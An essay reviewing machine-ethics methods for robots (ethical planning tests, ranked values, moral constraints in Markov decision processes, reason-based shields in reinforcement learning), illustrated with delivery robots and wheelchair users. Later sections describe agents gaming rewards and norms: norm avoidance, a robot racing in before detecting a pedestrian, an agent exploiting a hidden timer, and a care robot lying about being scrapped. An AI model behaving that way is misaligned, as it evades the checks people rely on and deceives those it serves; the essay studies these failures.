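| Event at step 2: the wheelchair user arrives | The robot is at the door | The user has lost their way through |

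In this invented example, the robot starts at the corner, and its goal is for the patient to have the medicine. Delivery is worth +10, blocking the wheelchair user's way through is worth −4, and everything else is worth 0. The plan "drive to the door, hand over" totals 6. If the robot first waits for two steps, the wheelchair user gets through before it drives in, and the total is 10.

Only the final state counts towards these totals, so the engineer has to choose the variables carefully. If the third variable recorded whether the pavement was blocked, it would return to "clear" as soon as the robot drove off, and the plan would look harmless. Lindner and colleagues leave the choice of variables to whoever builds the model, but suggest adding harm facts that stay true once they become true. Nearly all the obstruction that delivery robots cause is temporary, so an engineer who forgot to add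 these facts could get a favourable verdict on almost any plan.

### Five tests for a whole plan

Lindner and colleagues turn five ethical principles into tests that a program can run on a finished plan. Below, u stands for moral value.

| Test | A plan passes if | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | u(a) ≥ 0 for every action a in the plan | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarian | u(final state) ≥ u(s) for every state s that the robot could have reached | PSPACE-complete |
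| Do no harm | Every bad fact in the final state would still be true whichever of its actions the robot had skipped | co-NP-complete |
| Do no instrumental harm | No bad fact in the final state is a means to the goal | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | It passes the duty-based and instrumental-harm tests, the goal includes something good and nothing bad, and u(final state) > 0 | co-NP-complete |

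The do-no-harm test checks what would have happened if the robot had left out some of its actions. If leaving one out makes a later action impossible, the program skips the later one too. It has to try every combination of omissions, because two actions can each be enough to cause the same harm. For example, if a robot lowers a ramp across the pavement and then parks beside it, the pavement stays blocked when only one of those actions is left out.

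The test for instrumental harm deletes effects instead of actions. A harm is a means to the goal if deleting it from the effects of some of the robot's actions would stop the robot from reaching the goal. Otherwise the harm is a side effect, which this test allows.

Lindner and colleagues demonstrated the tests on two versions of the trolley problem. In the first, a bystander can pull a lever to divert a runaway tram from five people towards one. Only the do-no-harm test forbids this. In the second, the bystander can stop the tram by pushing a man off a bridge into its path. All the tests except the utilitarian one forbid this, partly because the model gives pushing a negative value in itself and partly because the man's death is what stops the tram.

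### Where the tests disagree about the medicine

The next table applies the tests to the plan "drive to the door, hand over" and to two variations. In the second column, waiting does harm because an added event, with a value of −10, makes the patient worse if the medicine has not arrived by step 3. In the third column, the medicine is routine again, but the wheelchair user is already in the narrow stretch. The robot plays its recorded request, the user backs out and can no longer get through, and the robot drives in.

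| Test | Routine medicine | Urgent medicine | Robot asks the user to back out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty-based | Permits | Permits | Permits |
| Utilitarian | Forbids | Permits | Forbids |
| Do no harm | Forbids | Forbids | Forbids |
| Do no instrumental harm | Permits | Permits | Forbids |
| Double effect | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

The utilitarian test forbids driving straight to the door when the delivery is routine, because waiting would give a total of 10 instead of 6. If the medicine is urgent, waiting gives 0, so driving straight to the door is the best available plan. The do-no-harm test forbids it in both cases, because the wheelchair user would have got through if the robot had stayed at the corner.

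The instrumental-harm and double-effect tests permit a routine delivery that blocks somebody, even though waiting would have harmed nobody. The handover would work just as well without the blockage, so the harm is only a side effect, and the last condition of double effect requires only that the good outweigh the bad. Obstruction by a delivery robot is nearly always a side effect, so both tests are too weak to protect bystanders on their own. They do flag the recorded request, because the robot can get in only if the user gives up their way through, which makes the harm the means of delivery.

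The duty-based test permits all three plans because the engineer rated every action as neutral. It would forbid the third plan if the engineer gave the recorded request a value of −1, so the result depends entirely on which actions the engineer has marked as wrong.

The do-no-harm test has a different weakness in that it permits a robot carrying urgent medicine to stay at the corner while the patient gets worse, because the robot did not cause the decline. Lindner and colleagues also define a stricter test, based on Asimov's first law, which forbids inaction when the robot could have prevented the harm. No plan for the urgent delivery passes this test, because the robot can avoid each harm only by accepting the other. The test also rules out every plan in both trolley problems.

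An earlier system, HERA, applied several principles to single actions. In *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel argue that a robot should know more than one principle so that it can hesitate and ask people for advice when they conflict. In one example, a care robot persuades an elderly man to exercise by claiming that it will be sent to the junkyard if he doesn't. Utilitarianism permits the lie because it benefits his health, but double effect forbids it because the robot uses his false belief as the means. By the same reasoning, double effect forbids a delivery robot to clear its path by falsely announcing an emergency. Asking for advice is harder on a pavement than in a home, because a robot that stops to ask may block somebody's way.

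### How hard the checks are

A program can run the duty-based test by going through the plan once. The do-no-harm test is much harder in the worst case, because a plan with 20 actions has 1,048,576 possible combinations of skipped actions. This test is co-NP-complete, which means roughly that one counterexample quickly shows that a plan fails, but no known method can always confirm quickly that a plan passes. The utilitarian test has to consider every state the robot could reach by any plan. It is PSPACE-complete, which makes it as hard in general as planning itself.

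These results describe the worst cases, and a short delivery plan with a few variables may take very little time to check. But they give a practical reason to prefer simple principles. A planner that has to consider hundreds of pavements may be able to check a plan against duties before the robot sets off, but not prove that no better plan exists.

Engineers can also build a principle into the search. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, rewrite the planning problem so that the planner can produce only permissible plans. For the duty-based principle, they remove every bad action. For do-no-harm, they mark each bad fact that an action produces and add to the goal the condition that no marked fact remains at the end. For utilitarianism, the program tries to reach the most valuable combination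 of facts first, then tries the others in descending order of value.

Their version of do-no-harm is simpler than the one above, because it checks only whether an action in the plan caused the harm. Their model also leaves out outside events. In the medicine delivery, an engineer would have to list the loss of the way through as an effect of stopping at the door. If the engineer missed it, the planner would treat the plan as harmless.

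The system can answer questions such as "Why did you stop at the door rather than wait?" by making a plan that includes the suggested action and comparing its moral verdict with that of the original plan. Krarup and colleagues tested the explanations online and analysed answers from 245 people. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the lever problem, with reasons based on one of three principles, and then predicted its verdict on pushing the man off the bridge. Predictions differed significantly depending on which principle the explanation used. Explanations that also covered the alternative action did not work significantly better. The study shows that people can learn a simple principle from one example, but it used only one pair of famous dilemmas and no real robot.

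### The blood-delivery robot

A robot usually has more than one principle to respect. *Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) ranks several principles and illustrates the method with a robot that carries blood around a hospital. When people are standing in its way, the robot can ask them to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud air horn, which clears the way at once but annoys them. The horn is also dangerous near the operating theatre.

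Grandi and colleagues write the robot's values as requirements on the whole history of a plan, using linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". A requirement that something must never happen covers every step, so even a temporary harm violates it. The first-ranked value is never to create danger, and the second is never to annoy anyone. The robot's delivery goals, which the researchers call desires, are to arrive and to arrive without delay.

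| Requirement | Ask, then move | Horn, then move |
|---|---|---|
| Never create danger | Met | Met far from the theatre, broken near it |
| Never annoy anyone | Met | Broken |
| Arrive | Met | Met |
| Arrive without delay | Broken | Met |

The program compares the two plans on the highest rank first and moves down to the next only if both plans meet the same requirements at that rank. The "morality level" determines where the desires rank. At level 3 they come below both values, danger and annoyance. At level 2 they come between the two, and at level 1 they come first.

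In a corridor far from the theatre, neither plan creates danger, so the plans tie on the first rank. For an ordinary delivery, at level 3, annoyance ranks second, so the robot asks. If surgeons are waiting for the blood, the operator can set level 2, which ranks the desires second. The robot then sounds the horn, because that meets both desires and asking meets only one.

Sounding the horn near the operating theatre violates the first-ranked value. The program decides at that rank without considering the desires, so the robot asks people to move even when the delivery is urgent. At level 1, the robot would sound the horn there too. Grandi and colleagues therefore say that this robot should use only levels 2 and 3.

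Each choice has a clear explanation, since a single value or rank always decides between two plans. Comparing two given plans is also fast, taking polynomial time. But checking whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, as is checking whether the robot can meet all its requirements at once.

However, a change of level places delivery above everything on the lower ranks, not just above courtesy. If a hospital put patients' privacy on the second rank, an urgent delivery would override that too. The ranking also does not account for amounts, so at level 2 the robot would annoy any number of people to avoid a short delay.

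The model also assumes that the horn always clears the way, but a visitor on crutches may not be able to move quickly, and someone startled by the horn could fall. The hospital would then have to count the horn as dangerous in the corridor too. Grandi and colleagues assume a single robot in a known, unchanging environment, where the result of every action is certain, and they leave tests on robots to future work.

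### Planning when the result is uncertain

On a real pavement, a robot that asks someone to move can't be sure that they will. Planners often represent such uncertainty with a Markov decision process. It lists the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each change of state. The solution is a policy, which says what to do in every state, so that the robot already has an instruction if the wheelchair user appears halfway through. The best policy satisfies the Bellman equation

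V(s) = max over a of Σ T(s, a, s′) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

where V(s) is the value of being in state s, T is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a, and R is the reward. The sum runs over all possible next states, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards.

In ethically compliant planning, the program looks for the policy that does the task best among those that satisfy a separate moral constraint. If harm to bystanders were instead a large penalty in the reward, a large enough reward for fast delivery would outweigh it. *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*, by Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, compares the best policy with and without the constraint and defines the "price of morality" as the largest loss of value in any state.

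Their paper adds the moral community, the set of individuals whose interests the system must consider. Every ethical system has one, but it may be implicit in the design. For example, a rule that a car must keep to its lane protects motorists but may not reflect the interests of cyclists or construction workers. Nashed and colleagues model the community explicitly, giving each member possible states and a value for each state. The program also estimates how the machine's actions are likely to change those states.

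They then define three constraints, each with a tolerance that the designer sets:

- Under the Golden Rule, an action may not reduce the expected value of any member by more than the tolerance.
- Under act utilitarianism, the total expected value for all members must be within the tolerance of the highest total available.
- Under the veil of ignorance, the designer hides some facts about personal circumstances, such as which lane a car is in. The values for the machine and for any other member may then differ by no more than the tolerance if their situations are otherwise the same.

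The Golden Rule limits the loss to each person, but act utilitarianism still lets customers' gains outweigh a bystander's loss.

Nashed and colleagues tested the constraints in a simulation of cars merging from two lanes into one, with two cars in each lane. A car with right of way could let another in or drive on, and each car lost one point for every time step it waited. Without a moral constraint, the car always drove on. Under act utilitarianism, it always gave way at tolerances below 1.8, sometimes gave way between 1.8 and 3.8, and never gave way at 3.8 or above. Under the Golden Rule, it sometimes gave way at tolerances below 0.48 and never above that.

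When the researchers added a chance of causing an accident, no policy satisfied the Golden Rule below a tolerance of 0.5, so the program stopped without producing one. They regard this as an advantage because it gives designers a reason to ask whether an autonomous system is suitable. A delivery operator in the same position could send a person instead or exclude the street from the robot's map.

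A more worrying result came from replacing the model of how the car's actions affect others with one in which every effect was equally likely. The car then drove on at every tolerance under both act utilitarianism and the Golden Rule. A robot could therefore pass its moral test because it cannot predict how its actions affect bystanders.

For simplicity, Nashed and colleagues also included only motorists in the simulation's moral community. They acknowledge that a real community could include cyclists, pedestrians and others, and that developers would have to meet the people affected to find out what they value. They think online surveys are not specific enough for this.

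### When the moral theories conflict too

People may disagree about which moral principle to apply even when predictions are good. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) describes a planner that can use several moral theories at once. Designers can put the theories in order of priority, or rank them equally if nobody can agree on an order.

The method builds on risk philosopher Hansson's hypothetical retrospection, a procedure in which people imagine looking back on a decision from each of its possible outcomes. Suppose a company can either make a beauty product or research a drug with a 50% chance of saving lives. If it chooses the beauty product, it may later regret missing the chance to save lives. If it chooses the research and fails, it has less reason for regret, because it knew about the risk and accepted it for a good purpose.

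The planner makes this comparison for whole policies. There is an objection to a policy in a particular outcome if, under some moral theory, another policy led to a better outcome and could have been expected to do better beforehand. The objection does not count if the policy is preferable under a higher-ranked theory. The planner multiplies the probability of each outcome by the number of objections in it and adds up the results. Kolker and colleagues call this total the policy's non-acceptability, and the planner chooses the policy with the lowest one.

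One test of the planner used a dilemma about a diabetic, Hal, who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. His next supply is 200 minutes away. Each ten-minute step without insulin carries a 60% chance of death for Hal and would carry a 10% chance for Carla. With their interests ranked equally, the planner chose theft, with a non-acceptability of 0.109. Adding a rule against stealing, also ranked equally, did not change the choice but raised the figure to 0.237. When Carla's life ranked above Hal's, the planner required Hal to stay at home.

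The planner took less than a tenth of a second on a laptop, but the problem had only 286 combinations of state and time. Kolker and colleagues expect the computing time to grow exponentially and recommend the method for small problems that need close ethical scrutiny. It might suit one robot on a narrow pavement, but probably not a whole delivery round.

If giving way is always the better action, any considerate delivery robot may stand beside a busy pavement all day without delivering anything. The planner therefore sets a budget for ordinary costs such as time, and removes policies whose expected cost exceeds it before comparing the rest morally. This lets the robot give way for a while and still finish its work.

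However, such a budget reverses the usual priority by putting delivery time ahead of protecting third parties. A constraint must hold however much it delays deliveries, but the budget rules out any policy that causes too much delay, even if no other policy protects the wheelchair user. An operator could set a very small budget and still claim that its robots chose the most ethical policy available.

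### A four-minute detour

In another invented example, a robot can either pass a wheelchair user on a narrow pavement or take a detour. The detour adds 4 minutes and, for simplicity, has no risk. Passing adds no time but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring the wheelchair user. The engineers count that injury as equivalent to 30,000 minutes (500 hours) of delay.

The expected penalty for passing is 30,000 ÷ 10,000 = 3 minutes, compared with 4 minutes for the detour, so a planner that minimises the expected penalty will pass. A planner with a risk ceiling of 1 in 100,000 will take the detour, because the 1 in 10,000 risk of passing is ten times that ceiling.

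The first planner's decision depends on numbers that nobody knows precisely. The robot would have taken the detour if the engineers had counted the injury as more than 40,000 minutes, or if the chance of injury had been greater than 1 in 7,500. Kolker and colleagues object more generally to putting every harm on one scale. If an injury counts as −10 and a death as −100, then ten injuries are as bad as one death, which many people would not accept.

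Their own method avoids the exchange rate but can give a stranger answer here. Suppose two moral theories have equal rank, one based only on the wheelchair user's safety and the other only on the customer's time. Passing is open to an objection only if the injury happens, so its non-acceptability is 0.0001. The detour certainly delays the customer, so its non-acceptability is at least 1. The planner would choose to pass, even if the injury were fatal, because the calculation doesn't include the size of the harm. If the wheelchair user's safety ranks first, the robot takes the detour because the objection to it no longer counts.

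The Golden Rule of Nashed and colleagues works more like the ceiling. If the wheelchair user is the only member of the moral community, passing reduces their expected value by 3 minutes, and any tolerance below 3 forbids it. A tolerance of 0.3 minutes would match the ceiling of 1 in 100,000 for this injury. But if the designers also include the customer and assume they expect the faster route, the detour reduces the customer's expected value by 4 minutes. A tolerance below 3 then forbids both options, and a tolerance between 3 and 4 permits only passing. Designers therefore need to decide whether to protect a customer's time as strongly as a bystander's safety.

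An economist might object that a ceiling on risk also weighs injury against delay, but implicitly. If the robot takes a 4-minute detour to avoid a risk of injury just above 1 in 100,000, it treats the injury as at least as bad as 400,000 minutes of delay. If the detour takes 40 minutes, the figure rises to 4 million, so the same injury counts for ten times as much only because the streets are laid out differently.

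That is a fair criticism of a ceiling on efficiency grounds. But the wheelchair user has not agreed to the risk and gets none of the time the robot saves, so it seems reasonable that their protection should not shrink when the detour gets longer. The objection is stronger when the robot carries urgent medicine, because a long detour could harm the patient. The ceiling should then cover the health risks to both the patient and the wheelchair user.

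A planner can also combine the two methods by first removing every option above the ceiling and then minimising expected cost among the rest. Suppose the robot can pass very slowly, which takes an extra minute and reduces the chance of injury to 1 in 200,000. That risk is below the ceiling, and the expected cost is 1 + 30,000 ÷ 200,000 = 1.15 minutes, so the planner would choose this option. But the ceiling covers only a single trip, and even a small risk adds up when a fleet makes thousands of them.

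### Who may set the weight and the ceiling

The operator can estimate the chance of injury well from its robots' data, but it is badly placed to decide how much an injury counts, because it gains the 4 minutes on every trip while somebody else bears the risk. Reducing the weight of an injury from 45,000 minutes to 30,000 would change the robot's route without changing anything that a passer-by could see.

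Kolker and colleagues leave the choice of moral theories to the people who must approve a system before its use. These may be its owners, regulators or the people it affects, and the groups are likely to choose differently. An owner may want a ceiling that keeps the service profitable, while wheelchair users may want one that keeps the pavement usable. A rule that treats their disagreement as a tie, as the equal ranking did in the detour example, could favour the owner without anyone intending it.

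It would be better for a city to set the ceiling, for the same reasons that it should decide which streets are open to robots. It should first hear from the people who would bear the risk. The operator could still choose the weight for decisions below the ceiling if it published that weight and let outsiders check its risk estimate.

Authority over urgent deliveries should be divided in a similar way. In the hospital, the clinical staff know whether a patient needs the blood immediately, so they should decide when to change the morality level. Neither they nor the operator should be able to select level 1. On the street, a pharmacist could decide whether a parcel is urgent, and the city could decide what a robot carrying an urgent parcel is allowed to do.

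## Training a delivery robot to act on moral reasons

A city can limit risk and an engineer can write a rule such as P3, but a robot on a crowded pavement also needs skills that are hard to write down, such as steering around people who change direction. Engineers often use reinforcement learning for this, in which the robot learns a policy by trial and error. They then need a way to train the robot to respect people whom the delivery target doesn't take into account.

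### What a delivery reward teaches

For her 2025 master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz trained a simulated robot to deliver packages. The delivery reward is 1 point for reaching the address and nothing for any other move. A discount factor of 0.9 reduces the point's value by 10% for each extra step. If the address is five moves away, driving straight there is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.66. If the robot waits one step for someone in the way, the delivery is worth 0.9⁵, or 0.59. Pushing the person aside adds no step and carries no penalty, so training on this reward alone favours pushing.

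The obvious remedy is a penalty for harm. In an invented example, a robot earns 10 points per delivery and loses 15 for pushing someone aside, and waiting for that person would cost it two deliveries in a shift:

```
Push:  12 deliveries × 10 points − 15 points = 105
Wait:  10 deliveries × 10 points             = 100
```

The robot scores more by pushing. If each delivery earned 5 points, pushing would score 45 and waiting would score 50, so the robot would wait. The penalty therefore protects the person only while a delivery is worth less than 7.5 points. An operator that raised the delivery reward to speed up its fleet could remove this protection without changing the penalty.

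Engineers can make the penalty larger, and in a small simulation they can calculate how large it has to be. Dargasz used a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that multiplies all the moral rewards and penalties by a weight. The method finds the smallest weight at which the highest-scoring policy is also the morally best one, as those rewards and penalties define it. When the robot always started from the same place, the weight was 0.53. When it could start anywhere, the weight rose to 3.56, because the robot might be one step from completing its delivery when it had to turn back for someone in danger. A weight that protects people for most of a journey can therefore be too small near the end of it.

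Small changes to the map also changed the weight. On a map with two bridges, it rose from 1.95 to 2.49 when a stationary person was placed on one bridge instead of the other. The method also requires the result of every action to be certain, but a pedestrian may not move when a robot asks.

### A package, a bridge and two people

*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping moral requirements out of the reward. The robot would use the delivery reward only to choose among actions that moral reasons permit.

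Their example is a package delivery on a grid, where a narrow bridge is the only way across a river. The agent (the simulated robot) starts on the northern shore and has to take a package to a square on the southern shore as fast as possible. People wander around and sometimes fall off the bridge. If the agent enters a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water. Anyone in the water drowns after a certain time unless the agent rescues them. At each step, the agent can move in one of four directions, stay idle or pull someone out of a neighbouring square.

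If a person is on the bridge, the agent should wait. If a person is drowning, it should interrupt the delivery and rescue them. The hard case is when someone on the bridge blocks the only way to someone who is drowning.

### From facts to permitted moves

The design starts with morally relevant facts. The simulation labels each state with the facts that hold in it, such as B when a person is on the bridge and D when a person is drowning. Default rules then turn these facts into reasons for doing something:

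```
Rule 1: B → wait
Rule 2: D → rescue
```

The philosopher John Horty formalises reasons as default rules, which apply unless something stronger defeats them. The agent also has a ranking of its rules, which determines which one prevails in a conflict. In the example, rescue ranks above waiting.

The program works out the agent's obligations from the facts, the rules and their order. A rule is binding if its fact holds, it does not contradict the other rules the agent has accepted, and no higher-ranked active rule defeats it. To find contradictions, the program compares the moves that would begin to fulfil each obligation. Two obligations conflict if they have no such move in common. Baum and colleagues assume somebody has supplied these moves for every state, and leave it to future work to have the agent learn them.

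A shield then removes every move that does not comply with the binding obligations. The agent's policy, learned from the delivery reward, chooses among the remaining moves, so no delivery reward, however large, can override the shield.

The agent starts with no rules and learns them from a moral judge, which may be a person or a program. When the agent does something wrong, the judge reports what the agent should have done and the reason. The agent adds this reason as a rule if it is new, and ranks the rule above those it followed on that occasion.

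### When waiting conflicts with a rescue

Suppose the agent is just north of the bridge. One person is on the bridge, and another is drowning beyond it. The agent has learned the obligations to wait and to rescue, but not yet which takes priority. The obligation to wait allows it to go left, right or up, stay idle or pull someone out. The obligation to rescue requires it to go down, onto the bridge. No move satisfies both obligations, so they conflict.

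Without a ranking, either rule is acceptable alone, and the agent picks one at random. If it picks waiting, the shield removes the move down, and the agent stays idle. The judge then reports that it should have carried out the rescue, because someone was drowning. The agent already has that rule, so it only adds the ranking. The next time it is in this position, the shield leaves only the move down, and the agent pushes the person on the bridge into the water.

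| Facts | Ranking | Obligation | Moves the shield leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Not needed | Wait | All except down |
| D | Not needed | Rescue | Down |
| B and D | None | Wait or rescue, at random | All except down, or only down |
| B and D | Rescue above waiting | Rescue | Down |

Baum and colleagues find it intuitively convincing that an agent with this ranking acts for good reasons, but many people would disagree. Hutler and colleagues' principle of nonmaleficence, for example, would forbid the push. A judge who accepted that principle would correct the agent whenever it drove onto the occupied bridge, and the agent would learn the opposite ranking by the same procedure.

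The 2024 paper allows for this by distinguishing two kinds of justification. An action is internally justified if the agent's reasons support it, and externally justified if all the reasons that actually exist support it. The shield can ensure only internal justification. Whether an action is also externally justified depends on what the judge has taught the agent.

### What the trained agent did

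The 2024 paper contains no experiments. Dargasz built and tested a version of the design in 2025, with two important changes. Her first rule forbids the agent from pushing anyone off the bridge, rather than requiring it to wait. She also separates constraints, which the shield enforces, from moral goals such as rescue. When the agent has a duty to rescue someone, a separate neural network takes control until nobody is left in the water.

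The agent has three networks. The delivery network and the rescue network each trained for 3,000 episodes, or practice runs, on a grid of 7 by 7 squares. Dargasz trained the third network as an adversary to look for the move most likely to push someone off the bridge, using 30,000 random starting positions. The shield blocks a move if this network's risk estimate exceeds 0.8. The agent then received 100 episodes of feedback from a judge, a program with fixed rules.

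For comparison, Dargasz trained a second agent for 30,000 episodes on a single reward that combined delivery, rescue and pushing. She used a weight of 3.45, slightly below the 3.56 that the calculation required. The table gives the results of 1,000 test runs in each setting. The rescue column compares successful rescues with the number of runs in which somebody was in the water.

| Test | Agent | Deliveries | Pushes | Rescues |
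|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original map | Reason-based | 1,000 | 44 | 631 of 631 |
| Original map | Reward-trained | 1,000 | 0 | 874 of 874 |
| Always starting in the conflict, 10% chance of drowning per step | Reason-based | 1,000 | 456 | 761 of 1,000 |
| Always starting in the conflict, 30% chance of drowning per step | Reason-based | 1,000 | 450 | 413 of 1,000 |
| Danger spot moved, no retraining | Reason-based | 1,000 | 0 | 99 of 396 |
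| Danger spot moved, no retraining | Reward-trained | 1,000 | 7 | 61 of 791 |
| Person moved to the other bridge, no retraining | Reason-based | 1,000 | 438 | Not reported |
| Person moved to the other bridge, no retraining | Reward-trained | 477 | 195 | Not reported |
| Larger map, 9 by 9 squares | Reason-based | 1,000 | 40 | 568 of 577 |

On the original map, the reason-based agent did what the judge had taught it. It detected a conflict in 44 runs, and all 44 of its pushes happened in those runs. The reward-trained agent pushed nobody, because it waited one step for the person on the bridge to move on, and it still reached the drowning person in time.

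Dargasz argues that this better score is misleading. In the simulation, people always drowned after the same number of steps, and the reward-trained agent had learned to exploit this even though she had hidden the timer. It had also learned where the other person would fall in and waited there. Neither strategy would help if the time and place varied. Her argument is plausible, but she could not test it directly, because the method for calculating the weight does not work when drowning is random. Nobody has yet compared her agent with one trained on a combined reward under varied conditions.

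The two tests with random drowning exposed a weakness in the reason-based agent. At a 30% chance of drowning per step, it pushed 450 people into the water and completed only 413 rescues. It did not adjust to the risk because its reasoning does not take probabilities into account. Dargasz considers some of this steadiness an advantage. She defines moral robustness as a guarantee that morally significant changes in behaviour are proportional to morally significant changes in circumstances. By this definition, a rise in the drowning risk from 10% to 11% should not suddenly change what the agent does, but a rise to 30% might well call for a change. She acknowledges the limitation and suggests letting the agent accept a rescue that is "well enough", so that it could wait for the bridge to clear when there is likely to be time.

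### Where the training failed

The most troubling result came from a map with two bridges, one blocked by a stationary person. Dargasz trained the reason-based agent on this map and then moved the person to the other bridge. The agent pushed the person off in 438 of 1,000 runs and never detected a conflict. The guarding network had learned that the danger was on the first bridge and did not recognise it on the second, so the shield did not stop the agent. The agent's rule against pushing was intact, so an inspector who read only its rules would have found nothing wrong. The reward-trained agent also failed this test, but with fewer pushes.

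On the same map, the agent also failed to make deliveries when Dargasz switched the shield on only after training the delivery network. The network had learned the shorter route across the blocked bridge, so the agent repeatedly tried to enter that bridge and completed none of its 1,000 deliveries. On a pavement, a robot like this might stand in front of a wheelchair user and keep trying to drive forward. When Dargasz trained the network with the shield on, it learned to use the free bridge, and the agent completed every delivery without pushing anyone.

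The judge and the networks also applied different versions of the same duties. The judge required the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone was on it, but the guarding network had learned only to avoid the final push. In a rescue, the judge required the agent to start with whoever had fallen in first, but the rescue network went to the nearest person, even if the agent had just pushed that person in. The judge could therefore find that the agent had broken its duties even when it had the right reasons in the right order. The same problem would arise with human judges. A pedestrian who tells a robot to "give way" may mean that it should stay out of the narrow stretch, while the robot has learned to stop a few centimetres from their feet.

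Using a separate network for each task reduces the retraining needed after some changes. When Dargasz moved the spot where people fell in, she had to retrain only the rescue network, while the reward-trained agent needed a new weight and complete retraining. But when the stationary person stood on a different bridge, she had to retrain both the guarding network and the delivery network.

On a larger map, a 9 by 9 grid with three bridges and four moving people, the reason-based agent still completed every delivery and nearly every rescue. Calculating the weight for the reward-trained agent exceeded the two-hour limit. Dargasz concludes that this calculation scales badly, but says that her own simulation needs substantial work before it is close to real deployment.

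*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) generalises the design to almost any AI agent. One module determines which types of action are permissible, another picks the most useful action, and a guard blocks violations. The paper illustrates the design with an AI therapy assistant and leaves a full evaluation to later work.

### Learning to avoid a norm

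*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026), a doctoral thesis, combines explicit reasoning with learning. It compares a reinforcement learning agent to Pinocchio, who will do anything for a reward, and gives the agent advisers in the role of Jiminy Cricket. The advisers represent stakeholders who may disagree, such as the user, the manufacturer and law enforcement. They argue about whether a norm applies in the present context. For example, one argument can suspend a ban on speeding, and another can reinstate it. The agent learns to do its task while complying with the norms that apply.

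In both designs, people can inspect the reasoning about what the agent ought to do, and the agent learns by practice how to do it. The designs differ in where the reasons come from. In one, a moral judge supplies them one at a time, after the agent has done something wrong. In Alcaraz's, the advisers' arguments are in place during training. Alcaraz also provides an algorithm that extracts these arguments from data, because writing every exception by hand would limit the approach.

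While developing this system, Alcaraz identified a problem called norm avoidance, which also applies to other agents that learn under norms. An agent can learn to create circumstances in which a norm no longer applies, and so reach its goal without violating the norm. Alcaraz likens this to reward hacking, in which an agent earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. The thesis proposes countermeasures and tests them in several settings. These differ in whether the agent or something else removes the grounds for the norm, and in whether the agent could have reached its goal while complying fully.

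A delivery robot could do something similar with P3, which makes it wait outside the narrow stretch if a person is approaching. A robot rewarded for speed might learn to avoid waiting by racing into the stretch just before its sensors classified somebody as approaching. The log would contain no violation, but the robot would still be in the wheelchair user's way.

Avoiding situations in which a constraint would stop the agent is sometimes desirable, as when the agent switched to the free bridge. It depends on whether the person the norm protects is better off. An operator cannot tell this from a count of violations, and would also have to measure how often people found their way blocked.

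An agent rewarded for fulfilling a duty can also learn to create situations in which the duty applies. Dargasz considered giving a point for every person rescued, but expected the agent would then push people into the water so that it could pull them out. So she gave the reward only when nobody was left in the water.

### A moral judge on a real pavement

Ordinary people should find it easy to give moral feedback in this form. A wheelchair user could say that the robot should have waited outside the narrow stretch because somebody was coming the other way. Giving a reason like this is much more natural for people than setting a penalty in points.

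But the judge may be wrong, and one correction sets the ranking for every later situation with the same facts. If a judge who has just seen a patient in distress ranks medicine above a clear pavement, the robot will apply that ranking to every parcel labelled "medicine". If a second judge ranks them the other way, each reason will outrank the other, because the published procedure never removes a ranking. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent feedback to future work.

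Dargasz accepts that no one can say conclusively which reasoning is sound, and that somebody has to decide who may act as judge. She suggests involving ethicists and giving the agent some initial reasons that a wide range of ethical theories support. She warns against relying on public opinion alone, since popular approval does not make a judgement right. For a delivery robot, the legal duty to yield would be a sensible initial reason. Without any initial reasons, the robot would have to obstruct somebody before the judge could correct it. Engineers can allow such mistakes in a simulation, but not when they affect real passers-by.

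The judge can also cite only facts that the robot already has labels for. The labels are always correct in the simulation, but on a street, cameras and software have to produce them. A robot with no label for "cannot step off the kerb" cannot learn a rule about it, however often people complain. Engineers would first have to add the label, and perhaps a new network to carry out the new duty. In Dargasz's version, they have to define and train the networks before the agent learns its reasons. Hand-written rules also require the robot to recognise the relevant facts, so this limitation is not a reason to prefer them to a moral judge.

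A more serious objection is that a street is very different from a small grid. The people in Dargasz's simulation follow fixed paths and do not react to the agent, whereas pedestrians hesitate, step aside or turn back. The agent has only two moral duties. The guarding network also assumes that at most one of the available moves could push somebody in, which is false when a robot has one pedestrian in front of it and another behind. If moving one person to another bridge can defeat the shield, a pavement where the people change every minute is a much harder test.

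A defender of the design could reply that the shield doesn't need training. On the 1.8 m pavement, P3's fixed check for 0.9 m of free width could replace the guarding network, and the robot would still learn by practice where to wait and when to take another street. The two-bridge experiment suggests that engineers should then switch the shield on from the start of training, so that the robot doesn't learn routes it can't use later.

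## When several robots share the space and the decision

A fixed check for 0.9 m of free width may protect a wheelchair user from one robot but fail with two. On the 1.8 m pavement, one robot against the wall leaves 1.2 m, which satisfies the rule, but a second robot opposite it reduces the gap to 0.6 m. If each controller takes the pavement width from a map and subtracts only its own robot's width, both calculate 1.2 m and record that their robot complied.

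Measuring the real gap helps if the other robot is already there, but two robots that arrive from opposite ends and check at the same moment will both find the place empty and move in. Programmers call this a race condition, and they usually prevent it by making each program reserve a shared resource before using it. A fleet needs a similar way to reserve narrow stretches of pavement.

### Adding up small risks

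Risk also accumulates across a fleet. In the earlier detour example, passing a wheelchair user had a 1 in 10,000 chance of injuring them. If a fleet makes 1,000 such passes a day, the expected number of injuries is 1,000 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 a day, or one every ten days. This could happen even if each robot's planner rated every pass as acceptable and no robot malfunctioned. A ceiling of 1 in 100,000 per pass would reduce the expected rate to one injury every 100 days, but if the operator then made ten times as many passes, the rate would return to one every ten days.

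If the injuries are independent, the chance of at least one in any ten days is about 63%. They may not be, because a whole fleet usually runs the same software, and a faulty update could cause several injuries in one afternoon.

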